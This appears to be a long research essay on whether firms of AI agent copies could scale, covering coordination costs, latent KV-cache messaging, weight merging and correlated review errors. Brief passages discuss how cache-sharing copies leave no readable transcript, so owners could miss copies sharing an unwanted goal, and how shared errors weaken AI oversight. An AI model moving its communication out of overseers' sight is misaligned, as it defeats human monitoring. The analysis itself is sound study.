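The newer Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes into the codebase, largely because each agent kept to its own files. In Gunther's terms, they reduced the overhead per pair of agents by giving up most interaction between agents. Only Sonnet 5 both worked on shared files and got most of its changes in. Appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference. Every game was bad, so even Sonnet 5's results show only that its agents cooperated smoothly, not that they produced useful output.

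### Cheaper messages

In many groups of agents, every member receives everyone else's messages. If each agent writes one page, each has 15 pages to read in a group of 16 and 127 in a group of 128. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2026) replaced this with ScaleMAS, a system modelled on the web. Agents publish short findings in a shared store and search it when they need something. A search returns a fixed number of results, however large the group is. A finding moves up the results when later findings cite it, and gradually moves down when the citations stop.

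This should make Gunther's *k* very small, because the amount each agent reads no longer grows with the group. But an agent may miss a finding it needs because it searched for the wrong thing or didn't know to search at all. Such a search could have helped the July agents, whose message board filled up within a day.

Qi and colleagues tested groups of one to 16 instances of Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that anyone can download. Going from one agent to 16 raised success from 38% to 65% in web research and from 24% to 56% in proving theorems. Gains in software repair stopped after eight agents. Qi and colleagues also devised a task in which agents look for contradictions planted in software manuals, and the share found rose from 4% to 29%. On a harder version, one Claude Sonnet 5 agent found 11% and eight found 58%. Qi and colleagues report that the system keeps improving up to 128 agents.

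They also compared methods that used similar amounts of computing, including agents that worked in parallel without communicating, which is the comparison needed to test Dai's argument.

| Task and model | With ScaleMAS | Alternative | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web research, Qwen3.5-9B | 8 agents, 60% | 16 agents reading one shared record, 26% | about 20 million each |
| Web research, Claude Sonnet 5 | 8 agents, 80% | 4 separate agents, 72% | about 3.5 million each |
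| Software repair, Qwen3.5-9B | 4 agents, 80% | 8 separate agents, 80% | 15.3 million against 28.3 million |

On this evidence, copies that share findings can do more per token than copies that work separately. Separate agents repeat each other's searches, so their token use roughly doubles whenever the group doubles. With ScaleMAS, token use in web research and in searches for contradictions grew more slowly than the number of agents, because agents reused what others had found. This is the best sign so far that one large group of copies can outperform several small ones.

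Some of the advantage doesn't come from cooperation. A single agent using ScaleMAS already did better than an ordinary single agent, perhaps because the system makes it write down its findings in an orderly way. The contradiction task also suits large groups because it rewards combining what different agents have read. It doesn't penalise false reports, so a bigger group can score higher partly by reporting more. Agents also never had to change a file that another agent was using, since published findings don't have to change the way a budget or a delivery schedule does.

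Brooks proposed another solution for human programmers, a "surgical team" in which specialists support one person in charge of the design. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, tested a version with AI agents building web applications. A coordinator divided the work between specialists, who could contact each other directly only when one part of the program depended on another. The surgical team produced work of similar quality to agents organised in other ways and used a similar number of tokens, but took longer. This result therefore provides little evidence that the structure raises the limit on a team's size.

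Wu and colleagues also varied the number of agents from one to 32, without the surgical structure, on eight projects such as an online shop and a library system. Tokens per agent were lowest at around eight agents, which they called the most efficient size. But the total number of tokens used for the same project rose with every increase in group size. The best size would have to be judged by the number, quality or speed of finished projects, which tokens per agent don't measure.

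### Training for teamwork

Nearly all these groups relied on instructions for how to coordinate. *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025), by the research organisation Epoch AI, argues that developers will soon train models to work together instead. Running several instances at once improves speed and reliability, and the paper expects these gains to grow as tasks become longer. Parallel instances can interfere with each other and can also benefit from sharing what they learn, so they need to coordinate. Fixed roles and rules for how many helpers to start may work for one product, but they can't cover every task. A model trained by trial and error in groups could learn when to divide the work and how to settle a conflict over a file.

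Epoch AI compares this to how users of older models got better answers by adding "let's think step by step" to a question, until developers trained models to reason without the reminder. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect. A developer can score one model's reasoning by checking its answer, but when a group fails, the developer has to work out which member caused the failure, a problem Ngo raised about training collectives.

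The argument also depends on how much of the economy's work can be divided. Epoch AI believes most economically important tasks can be split into parts that need little shared context, but calls the share an open question. Training can teach copies to write shorter messages and avoid collisions, which would lower *k*. It could also teach them to notice that a Minecraft wall needs only one agent. But training can't enable copies to do two steps at the same time when one step depends on the other's result.

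There are few direct tests. *Building an Economy of AI Minds*, from the Kempner Institute, reports that a group of agents that had adapted through practice problems reached 57% accuracy, compared with 51.9% for a single agent built on the same model. The gain fits Epoch AI's prediction, but it is small, and a single agent might also improve with practice. OpenAI's training for teamwork may explain why the July agents cooperated so readily, but they still had coordination costs, and no group without that training faced the same situation for comparison.

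Results for other models suggest there is much to improve. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two models working together on code did worse than one alone. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) points out that few tests measure long collaborations in which each agent sees only part of the situation, so developers have had few benchmarks to guide improvement.

A fair test of Epoch AI's prediction would start with two identical models. Researchers would train one alone and the other in groups, using the same amount of computing, and then run teams of each on new tasks with equal token budgets. They would give the model trained alone the best coordination instructions they could write. If the team trained together still did better, and its lead grew as the teams went from ten members to 100, group training would have raised the limit on team size. If its lead stayed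 the same, group training would have made each member more useful without changing how far the team could grow.

### Which scaling curve would favour each position

Experiments with teams of ten can't show whether adding copies keeps raising output. In the first table, ten copies produce 6.9 units whether the cost per pair is 0.0001, a hundredth of that or zero. At 1,000 copies, output is 6.6 units with the highest of these costs and more than 19 with the other two. An experiment that stops at ten may measure how much of the work must be done in sequence, but it reveals almost nothing about the cost per pair that would limit a very large firm. A useful test needs hundreds of copies, more work as the group grows, and jobs that depend on each other about as much as they do in a real company.

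Dai and Patel's arguments would be best supported if output rose nearly in proportion to the number of copies. If 1,000 copies produced close to ten times as much as 100 on connected work, using the same number of tokens per unit of output, they would have escaped most coordination costs at that size. Dai's argument could still hold if output per copy fell as copies were added, provided the decline began at a much larger size than in a human firm doing the same work. To show a benefit from common ownership, the 1,000 copies would also have to outproduce ten separate groups of 100 with the same total budget.

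If output rises quickly as copies are added and then flattens or falls, that would support the view that information costs remain, provided the copies have also shown that they want the same thing. The flattening or fall should then begin at fewer copies when the parts of the work depend more on each other, and at more copies when communication becomes easier. Mieczkowski and colleagues found the first pattern in teams of up to five. Qi and colleagues' results point towards the second, although in tasks where agents mostly add findings and rarely have to change each other's work.

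Conflicting goals could produce the same bend, because copies lose time when they bargain over a file, as they do when they misunderstand each other. Researchers could distinguish these causes by running each group size twice, once normally and once with software that truthfully answers every request, as Yadav and colleagues did with ten instances. If the gap between the two curves widens as copies are added, and paying copies to share narrows it, then the copies' own goals partly limit the firm.

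## Whether merged weights, pooled memories and latent messages remove the limits

In most multi-agent experiments, the copies communicate in words. But a copy could also send another copy part of its internal state, read a memory that all the copies write to, or take on the changes that training made to another copy's weights. If these methods worked perfectly, keeping two copies consistent would take almost no effort, and a firm of copies could grow much larger than one that depends on written messages.

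### Passing on an internal state

When a language model reads a text, each of its layers computes two sets of numbers for every token, a key and a value, and stores them in a KV cache. To choose the next token, the model compares numbers computed from the latest token with the stored keys and draws most on the values whose keys match best. The cache is therefore an instance's working memory of what it has read, and an operator can copy it to another instance.

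An exact copy can use the sender's cache immediately, because it searches the keys with the same weights the sender used to compute them. A model with different weights represents the same idea with different numbers, so it needs the cache translated first.

*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) presents LatentMAS, a system for instances of one model. In one version, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver work on a question in turn. Each instance feeds its last layer's output back in as its next input, for up to 80 steps, instead of reasoning in text. It then passes its whole cache to the next instance, which adds it in front of its own cache. Only the solver writes an answer in words. On nine question sets in mathematics, science, common sense and programming, LatentMAS was up to 14.6% more accurate than single models and groups that used text.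 It also produced at least 70% fewer output tokens and ran about four times as fast. Its average gain over the same chain using text was only 2.8%, a figure that *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, 2026) takes from Zou and colleagues' results.

In theory, one latent step can carry as much information as 236 to 471 tokens of text, depending on the size of the model, because it consists of thousands of numbers, while a token is one choice from a fixed vocabulary. Zou and colleagues also prove that a receiver given the sender's cache behaves as if it had received the sender's output directly. So if the sender has only read a report, its cache gives an exact copy no information that the report wouldn't, though it saves the copy the time needed to read it.

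The cache for a text can also hold information from what the sender read before it. Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, gave a model some worked examples followed by a question, then deleted the part of the cache that held the examples. The model answered 62.3% of questions correctly, compared with 58.4% when it never saw the examples and 63.4% when the examples stayed in the cache. The question's part of the cache had therefore kept most of the benefit of the examples without taking up more room.

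Fu and colleagues' main system connects different models through a small network trained to translate one model's cache and blend it into the other's. This was 3.1% to 5.4% more accurate than exchanging text, and on average 2.5 times as fast. In one timing test, the text exchange took 1.6 seconds, mostly because the sender had to write 80 tokens one after another, while the cache exchange took less than half a second. Copies should also communicate faster this way, but they may not become more accurate. The models in these tests got different questions right, so each had something to add, whereas copies have all learned the same things in training.

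Work from 2026 shows that similar models can exchange caches more easily. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) describes a method that blends the caches of larger and smaller models without training, as long as the caches have the same dimensions. Its experiments used only models that split text into tokens in the same way. The methods compared in *Prefill-Free Cross-Family KV Cache Transfer for Heterogeneous Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) have to fit a mapping to sample data before they can transfer caches between families such as Llama and Qwen. Other systems don't send caches. Interlat, for example, sends only the states of the last layer, according to *A Token/KV-Cache Communication Media Selection and Resource Allocation Strategy for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026).

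### What gets through

A receiver could score better without using what the sender had worked out, so Cheng and colleagues sometimes gave it the cache from a different question. In one test, only the sender saw four invented facts, each linking a made-up name to a made-up word, and the receiver had to say which name went with a given word. With the right cache, the receiver, an instance of the model Qwen3-8B, answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. With a cache about irrelevant facts, it got 24% right, about what guessing would give. With the cache from another question, it got only 11% right, because it usually followed the wrong facts.

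On ordinary test questions, which the receiver could answer without help, swapping the caches made almost no difference. The same model solved 93.7% of a set of school mathematics problems with either cache. On medical questions, blanking the cache lowered the score by 14.7 points, but swapping it for another question's cache lowered it by only 0.4. The receiver needed a well-formed cache, but it hardly mattered which question the cache was about. LatentMAS's gains on such questions are therefore poor evidence that its instances passed each other useful information. This fits team theory, which holds that a message has value only if the receiver doesn't already have the information in it.

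Patel writes in *What fully automated firms will look like* that it is hard to beat sending "lossless latent representations" to an exact copy. In the test with invented facts, some models came close to lossless transfer and others didn't. Mistral-Nemo-12B answered 85% of the questions from the cache, but nearly all of them when the facts were in its prompt as text. Llama-3.2-3B couldn't use the cache at all. Cheng and colleagues also tested a system that sends only 11 of the model's 36 layers. It scored 32% with the right question's cache and 23% with the wrong one. Cache-to-Cache scored 23% with either. The test is a little unfair to Cache-to-Cache, since Fu and colleagues trained it on text that both models had read, not on facts known only to the sender.

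The best evidence that sharing caches can work better than sending text comes from questions where each instance sees only part of the relevant information. In *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026), instances of a small model that shared caches answered 22 of 65 such questions exactly right, only seven more than instances that shared text. The caches averaged 279 megabytes per question, while a 500-word message takes about 3 kilobytes. Sharing caches saved an estimated 0.6 seconds, but sending 279 megabytes over a 100-megabit internet connection takes about 22 seconds, so the method suits machines in the same data centre better than branches in different countries.

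Caches also grow as copies pass them on. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes a chain of instances in which each one passes on everything it inherited, plus the cache from its own instructions and reasoning. If every copy adds the equivalent of 2,000 tokens, the hundredth passes on the equivalent of 200,000, and the receiver has to fit all of them into its context.

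### How much one instance can take in

OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a context window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input. A central instance that took messages from 1,000 copies at once could therefore accept about 920 tokens from each, or roughly 700 words. If each copy had already filled its own context, the central instance could take in only about a thousandth as much text as the copies had. Latent messages don't avoid this limit when the receiver adds the sender's cache to its own, because the cache takes up as many positions as the tokens and latent steps that produced it.

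Models have also tended to become less accurate as their contexts fill. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compares 26 models on documents of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. At the longer length, the median model's accuracy fell by 10.4 percentage points, and three large Llama models lost more than 25 points. Many models also became more likely to invent answers about things the documents didn't mention. One model's accuracy didn't fall, so the decline isn't inevitable.

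The newest models do much better, at least at finding things. OpenAI's announcement of the same model, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a test with eight similar items hidden in a long text. Astra scored 100% on texts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on texts of up to a million. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 91.5% and 73.8% on the same lengths. These are OpenAI's own figures, and finding an item is easier than working out what 1,000 reports imply together. Still, they suggest that text length alone is becoming a smaller problem for a central instance.

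### One memory for every copy

Copies could instead write what they learn to a shared store and look up only what they need. One copy could also condense the store into a summary that every copy loads before starting work.

Identical weights already make shared reading cheaper. If 1,000 instances of one model begin with the same handbook, they would all compute the same cache for it, so the provider can compute it once and reuse it. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million tokens of new input and $0.40 per million tokens of cached input. For 1,000 instances and a handbook of 100,000 tokens, reuse cuts the cost from $800 to about $40. The reused cache is a latent message already in everyday commercial use. Reuse works when the shared text comes first in every context, because the cache for each token depends on everything before it.

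Summaries lose details. OpenAI's programming tool, Codex, has long summarized an agent's earlier work when its context fills up, and OpenAI admits that each summary can leave out why a fix failed or how a component behaves. With Astra, Codex can also keep notes that carry over between contexts, and the agent can search its earlier contexts for anything the notes missed. This is a sensible way to preserve one agent's own history, but in a firm, the copy that writes the summary also has to guess what 999 other copies will need to know.

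Old and contradictory entries may do more harm than missing ones. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, hid a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a longer text and asked five small models for the code. The one model that Liu tested with up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant text still got at least 96% right. When Liu replaced the irrelevant text with similar statements about secret codes, some of which gave the river a different code, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% at 8,000 tokens and above. In shorter texts, nearly all the loss came from conflicting codes for the river rather than codes for other things.

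Liu attributes the failure to competition for attention. A model divides a fixed amount of attention among all the tokens in its context, and near-copies of the right statement take much of its share. Across about 126,000 trials, attention on the right statement explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how badly the models did, depending on the model, while the length of the text explained at most 8%. Liu didn't change the attention directly, so this doesn't prove that the loss of attention caused the errors.

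The test also has a simpler problem, which is that nothing in the text marked which code was right, so even a perfect reader could only have guessed. The result is therefore weaker evidence about the models than about how to keep a shared store. Suppose 1,000 copies record the prices of 10,000 parts, and each price changes once a month. If nobody deletes old entries, after a year the store holds 13 prices for every part. Dating the entries would let a copy find the latest price, but two copies may have recorded different prices on the same day because they spoke to different suppliers. Someone then has to find out which price is right, or whether both are.

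### Putting what copies have learned into one set of weights

A shared memory store holds what copies can write down. A skill learned through further training is in a copy's weights, so a firm that wanted every copy to have it would have to merge the copies' weights.

The simplest way to merge the copies' weights is to average them, number by number. Another is to calculate how training changed each copy's weights and add all these changes to the original weights. Developers have had some success with both methods, mostly when the copies started from the same weights and hadn't diverged much.

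A toy model with two weights, *a* and *b*, both starting at zero, shows what can go wrong. The model answers a tax question with *a*, and the correct answer is 1. It answers a pump question with 0.6*a* + 0.8*b*, and the correct answer is 2. One copy trains on tax and another on pumps, both by the usual method of repeatedly moving the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest.

| How the model gets its weights | *a* | *b* | Tax answer (should be 1) | Pump answer (should be 2) |
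|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on tax only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Training on pumps only | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Averaging the two copies | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Adding both changes | 2.2 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Training on tax, then on pumps | 1.84 | 1.12 | 1.84 | 2 |
| Training on both together | 1 | 1.75 | 1 | 2 |

Some weights would give correct answers to both questions, but neither averaging nor adding produces them, because both skills use *a*. If the pump answer depended only on *b*, adding the changes would make both answers correct.

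Merging weights becomes harder as the number of copies grows. Averaging 1,000 copies keeps only a thousandth of a change that one copy made. What every copy has learned survives, but what a single copy learned about its own customers nearly disappears. This is the local knowledge Hayek thought planners would lack. Adding the changes together keeps each lesson at full strength but also accumulates their side effects. If each copy's training shifts the answers in another copy's field by 1% of the size of a lesson, 999 such shifts total about a third of the size of a lesson if their directions are random, and about ten times its size if they all go the same way.

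Training a model on tax and then on pumps spoils its tax answer, which is a small case of catastrophic forgetting. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that a network spreads its knowledge over all its weights, so training it on something new overwrites what it learned earlier. Researchers first saw this in tiny models more than 35 years ago, and it still happens in large language models. A model that could keep adding to its knowledge without such losses would be capable of continual learning.

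IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* lists three ways to reduce forgetting. A developer can mix old examples into the new training, protect the weights that matter most for old skills from large changes, or add new weights for new skills. Google's Nested Learning, a more recent method, updates some parts of the network often and others rarely. Google reports that its prototype beat a standard model at predicting text and at common-sense reasoning, and beat two less common designs at finding details in long texts. But Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, says Google's results do not solve the problem.

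People in the industry disagree about how soon someone will solve it. Transformer reports that in 2025 Patel expected it to remain a serious obstacle for years, while Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. The notes and searches that OpenAI introduced with Astra in September 2026 help an agent remember, but they work through its context and don't change its weights.

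Merging works when copies combine their changes often enough. Developers train large models on many machines, each with its own copy of the weights and its own share of the examples, and the machines normally combine their changes after every step. Researchers have also trained models on machines that work separately for hundreds of steps before combining. In both cases the copies return to the same weights before they have moved far apart, whereas a copy that has spent six months on tax law has had much longer to change.

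Patel compares his central AI chief executive to Tesla's self-driving software, which learns from the records of millions of drivers. This is closer to the last row of the table than to merging, because one model trains on everybody's experience. Joint training avoids most of the interference, and new material grows only in proportion to the number of copies, so processing it need not limit the firm's size. But the firm has to collect the records, train on them together with enough old material to prevent forgetting, and test the result. Until the firm finishes, each copy has only the new information it gathered itself.

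### Specialised or compatible

A firm can choose how often its copies combine what they have learned. Patel guesses that a human-level model might have more than a trillion weights. At two bytes each, a trillion weights take 2 terabytes. A copy with a 100-gigabit-per-second connection needs almost three minutes to send them and just as long to receive the merged version. A firm could easily do this every night, but merging every second would require a far faster network or much smaller updates.

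Frequent merging also keeps copies similar, which is a disadvantage if the firm wants specialists. A tax copy that returns to the common weights every night may never become as good at tax as one that trains on nothing else for a year. But the more a specialist's weights change, the harder it is to merge them with those of other copies, and the less reliably other copies can read its cache. This loss of compatibility need not be abrupt. Fu and colleagues mention an earlier system that reuses caches between models trained further from the same original. Nobody has measured how long copies can work apart before merging and sharing caches stop being worthwhile.

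The firm could leave the shared weights unchanged and store each specialist's training as a separate file of changes. Any copy could then load the tax file for one job and the pump file for the next. This works well when a job needs one skill at a time. If a fault involves both a pump and its control software, a single copy would need to load two files at once, and they may interfere with each other, as the two skills in the table do. If no copy loads both, the pump specialist and the software specialist have to exchange messages.

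### Would such minds still trade or teach?

Some writers draw a stronger conclusion than Patel. They argue that people need markets, contracts and schools only because they can't combine their minds. In their view, an AI system that had mastered contract law could send the relevant weights to another, which would gain years of experience in milliseconds. They conclude that copies would have no reason to trade with each other.

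If only one of two exact copies has learned anything since they separated, the other can gain all of that knowledge by loading the new weights. If both have learned something, loading the new weights erases what the receiver had learned, which is more like replacing an employee than teaching one. Sending only the relevant weights is harder, because a network's knowledge of a subject such as contract law isn't stored in one place.

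The receiver, or its owner, also has to check the new weights. Training on insecure code made one model give dangerous advice about marriage, so a file that improves a copy's pump repairs might also change its goals. Programmers can copy each other's code, but they still spend much of their time integrating it and checking that it is safe. A firm would need to test a skill only once for all its copies, so checking would still cost far less than teaching each worker separately.

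Defenders of the idea reply that a sufficiently general model will already have nearly every skill, so the rest of a job would mostly be knowing who the clients and colleagues are and what they want, which a short summary could hold. The leading models already write software, draft legal documents and prove theorems with one set of weights, which supports the claim about skills. Whether a summary could hold the rest depends on the job. It may be enough for a copy that answers questions about tax returns, but a copy that has spent months finding out why one factory's pumps fail may have thousands of small observations and may not know which will matter.

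Trade also helps allocate scarce resources, and sharing weights doesn't remove that need. Two copies that want the same thing for the firm may still need the same chip at the same moment. They have no reason to haggle or lie, but someone has to work out which job is worth more. If computing time had a price, each copy could compare that price with the value of its own job, without having to understand the other's. The firm might therefore keep internal prices long after it stopped needing contracts.

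### Whether words are a useful bottleneck

In a footnote, Patel has second thoughts about latent messages. If copies can send only a limited number of discrete tokens, they have to work out what matters before sending them. He compares this to leaders who make their staff keep things simple, and adds that the tokens don't have to be in a human language.

Suppose an instance checks a supplier's price. It first believes the price is £40, then discovers that this was last year's price and the new one is £46. A note would contain only the £46. The instance's full cache would also contain the £40, and Liu's results suggest that receivers handle conflicting figures like these worst. But the cache might also show how the instance found the mistake, which could help a copy checking a different supplier.

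The evidence doesn't settle which effect is larger. In *When Latent Agents Lie*, small models that shared caches did better than those that shared text, but small models may write poor summaries, and a stronger model might lose less by sharing text. Fu and colleagues' experiment with the deleted examples shows that a latent message can be compact, so a firm could limit the size of messages without requiring text.

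The firm's owner has her own reason to prefer that copies communicate in words. Cheng and colleagues point out that a relayed cache leaves no transcript that people can read. Copies that used caches might coordinate better, but the owner would find it harder to notice if they shared a goal that she didn't.

### A test with 64 specialists

Researchers could test all three channels by inventing 64 machines that no model could already know about. They would give each machine to a different copy of a model, which would spend a month repairing it and train on what it learned. During the month, the researchers would change some of the machines' parts so that early notes became out of date. They would then set problems involving faults within one machine and faults that appear only when two machines work together.

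The 64 specialists would attempt these problems twice, first by writing to each other and then by passing caches. The researchers would compare them with an instance that used only the pooled notes, a model made by merging the specialists' weights, and a new model trained on all the records. Each method would have the same budget, with merging, training and moving data counted against it. To check that any improvement came from the content, the researchers would sometimes substitute a cache from the wrong problem, as Cheng and colleagues did, or weight changes from the wrong machine.

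The researchers would repeat the test with eight machines and with 512. Patel's single mind would be a realistic prospect if the merged model repaired each machine as well as that machine's specialist did, solved the joint faults better than the specialists could by writing to each other, and performed as well with 512 machines as with eight. If the merged model's repairs got worse as the researchers added machines, but the specialists' repairs did not, merging would have its own limit, and a large firm of copies would still need departments that send each other messages.

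## Whether copies can check one another

Frequent merging and shared memories would make copies more alike, which would help them agree. But this similarity would also make them more likely to share the same mistakes, which is a problem when a firm asks one copy to check another's work or several copies to try different approaches.

Suppose a design has 1,000 possible faults and its author catches 900 of them. A reviewer who misses 10% of faults, independently of the author, would miss ten of the remaining 100. If the reviewer is instead a copy of the author that misses 60% of them, 60 faults remain. The copy is still useful, since it catches 40 faults, but a manager who assumed that its errors were independent of the author's would expect customers to find ten faults rather than 60. Adding another copy may not help much if most of those 60 are faults that no copy would notice.

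### How many opinions a group of copies is worth

Suppose *n* workers vote on a series of questions, and *r* is the correlation between any two workers' errors. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they are always wrong on the same questions. The group is then worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent workers. If *r* is 0.3, 100 copies are worth about 3.3 independent workers, and so are 1,000 copies, because the result can never exceed 1/*r*. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the example of a thousand voters with a correlation of 0.1, who are worth about ten. In the design example, the correlation between author and reviewer is about 0.56, so the two together are worth 1.3 independent checkers.

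The formula comes from setting two variances equal and solving for *m*, the number of independent workers. If each worker is right with probability *p*, the share of workers who are right varies between questions with variance *p*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*, according to *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026). For *m* independent workers, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*.

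Voting removes random slips, but it can't correct a mistake that most of the copies make, so a steadier vote is not always more accurate. Suppose copies are always right on the easy half of the questions and right 60% of the time on the hard half, and their slips are independent. Each copy is right 80% of the time, *r* is 0.25, and the majority of a very large group is almost always right. Now suppose they are right 90% of the time on four-fifths of the questions and 40% of the time on the rest. Each copy is still right 80% of the time and *r* is still 0.25, but the majority is now almost always wrong on that last fifth of the questions.

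### Measurements on copies of one model

Li and Hai (2026) provide the most direct measurement in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*. They had 28 models approve or reject 1,557 items, including short programs, solutions to mathematics problems and factual claims. Each model judged every item once with no randomness and three times with some. Across repeated runs of one model, the errors had an average correlation of 0.84 and a median of 1.00. Taking the majority of three runs therefore lowered the penalty for errors by only 0.001, on a scale where majority voting typically scored about 0.6.

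For publicly downloadable models from different families, the correlation was about 0.6. These figures describe an underlying tendency to approve or reject, and are usually higher than the *r* in the formula above. They still imply a limit to how much adding voters can help. In Li and Hai's voting model, if each voter is right 80% of the time and the correlation is 0.6, even an unlimited number of voters will be wrong about 14% of the time.

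Requiring every reviewer to approve a program doesn't help if they all make the same errors. Three reviewers who each pass 10% of bad programs would together pass 0.1% of them if their errors were independent, but 10% if their errors were identical.

*AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) reports another experiment, in which models voted on people's behalf. Claude cast the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of the voters, and Llama did so for 84% to 90%. Using five runs instead of one did not measurably reduce errors for the group of voters the models represented worst.

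Copies seem to differ more when they search for faults than when they give a verdict. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two fresh instances of the same model both found about 52% of the errors that at least one of them found. For reviewers built on different models, the overlap was 37% to 46%. A second copy therefore catches some faults that the first happened to miss. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites earlier work in which combining several reviews of a code change raised an accuracy score by up to 44%.

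In Song's experiment, two reviews by copies found 42.7% of the planted errors, while one review by a copy and one by a different model together found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Song also could not verify most of the records for the same-model reviews.

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, found large differences between reviewers. They gave two models 116 programming problems and had each program reviewed by a copy of the model that wrote it or by the other model. The reviewer could rewrite the program but not run it. The table shows the share of programs that passed hidden tests.

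| Author | No review | Reviewed by a copy | Reviewed by the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |

A copy of GPT-5.5 repaired 21 of GPT-5.5's 33 failed programs and broke six that had worked. It left 36% of the failures unrepaired, which is better than the copy in the design example did. Claude's copy repaired three of Claude's ten failures and broke three working programs. GPT-5.5 also repaired three of those ten, but it broke 13 working programs. Ten failures are too few for a precise comparison, but being a different model clearly doesn't by itself make a reviewer better.

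### Different models share many mistakes

A firm that replaces its reviewing copies with another company's model may gain less independence than it hopes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Some of this agreement is unavoidable, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. But more accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies.

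Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, using a different measure. It subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce, since two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions. If the trend continues, a firm will find it harder to buy an independent second opinion as models improve.

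*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the effective-number formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Together they were right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and an estimated 94% for nine independent ones. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

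Kohli estimates that ten people would be worth between four and six independent judges on such tasks. This comparison favours people, because Kohli treats the majority answer of 100 people as correct. When most people make the same mistake, a model that avoids it therefore counts as wrong.

These studies of different models show how much independence Dai's firm could gain by hiring models other than its own, but none of them measures copies directly.

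### Whether models favour their own work

A reviewer might also approve bad work because the work resembles its own. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge answers from 39 models to difficult questions, without access to the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were more like their own. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B to be right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 67%, but on a multiple-choice version of the questions, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and Llama 51%. After adjusting for the models' real accuracy, they still found the preference in all nine judges, with correlations between similarity and score ranging from 0.35 to 0.65.

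If a judge and an author believe the same wrong answer, the judge marks it as right, even if it doesn't recognise the author or want it to succeed. A judge that answered every question exactly as the author did would give the author full marks, however many of the answers were wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that judges also underrate models more accurate than themselves, because a judge can't give credit for a correct answer that it believes is wrong.

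Goel and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that models prefer text they have written. This could be a separate bias towards familiar wording, which would affect copies most strongly. Shared errors are probably the harder problem for a firm, because an editor could disguise the author's style, but that would not help the judge find the errors in the answer.

### Making copies differ

The easiest way to make copies differ is to add randomness to their choice of words. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. They scored the answers for similarity in meaning, with unrelated answers scoring 0.1 to 0.2. The average similarity between one model's answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between different models' answers was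 0.71 to 0.82. Even with a sampling method designed to increase variety, 61% of pairs of answers from the same model scored above 0.8.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that unrelated answers are a poor comparison. A metaphor comparing time to a river and one comparing it to a thief express different ideas, but such pairs score about 0.7 for similarity because they share a subject and a style. Jiang and colleagues' pairs still show some sameness, since they scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. In Schaeffer and colleagues' test of 15 models, 80% of the answers compared time to a river. People often make that comparison too, and neither study measured how varied human answers would be.

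Different instructions helped a little. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked for more original metaphors, the share of classifiable answers using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of different ideas did not rise significantly. On Kohli's judging task, new wording and more randomness left the nine models worth about 2.2 independent judges. Asking them to reason step by step lowered this to 1.9, perhaps because they reasoned towards the same mistakes. In Song's test, reviewer instances that had not seen the author's conversation did not do significantly better than those that had.

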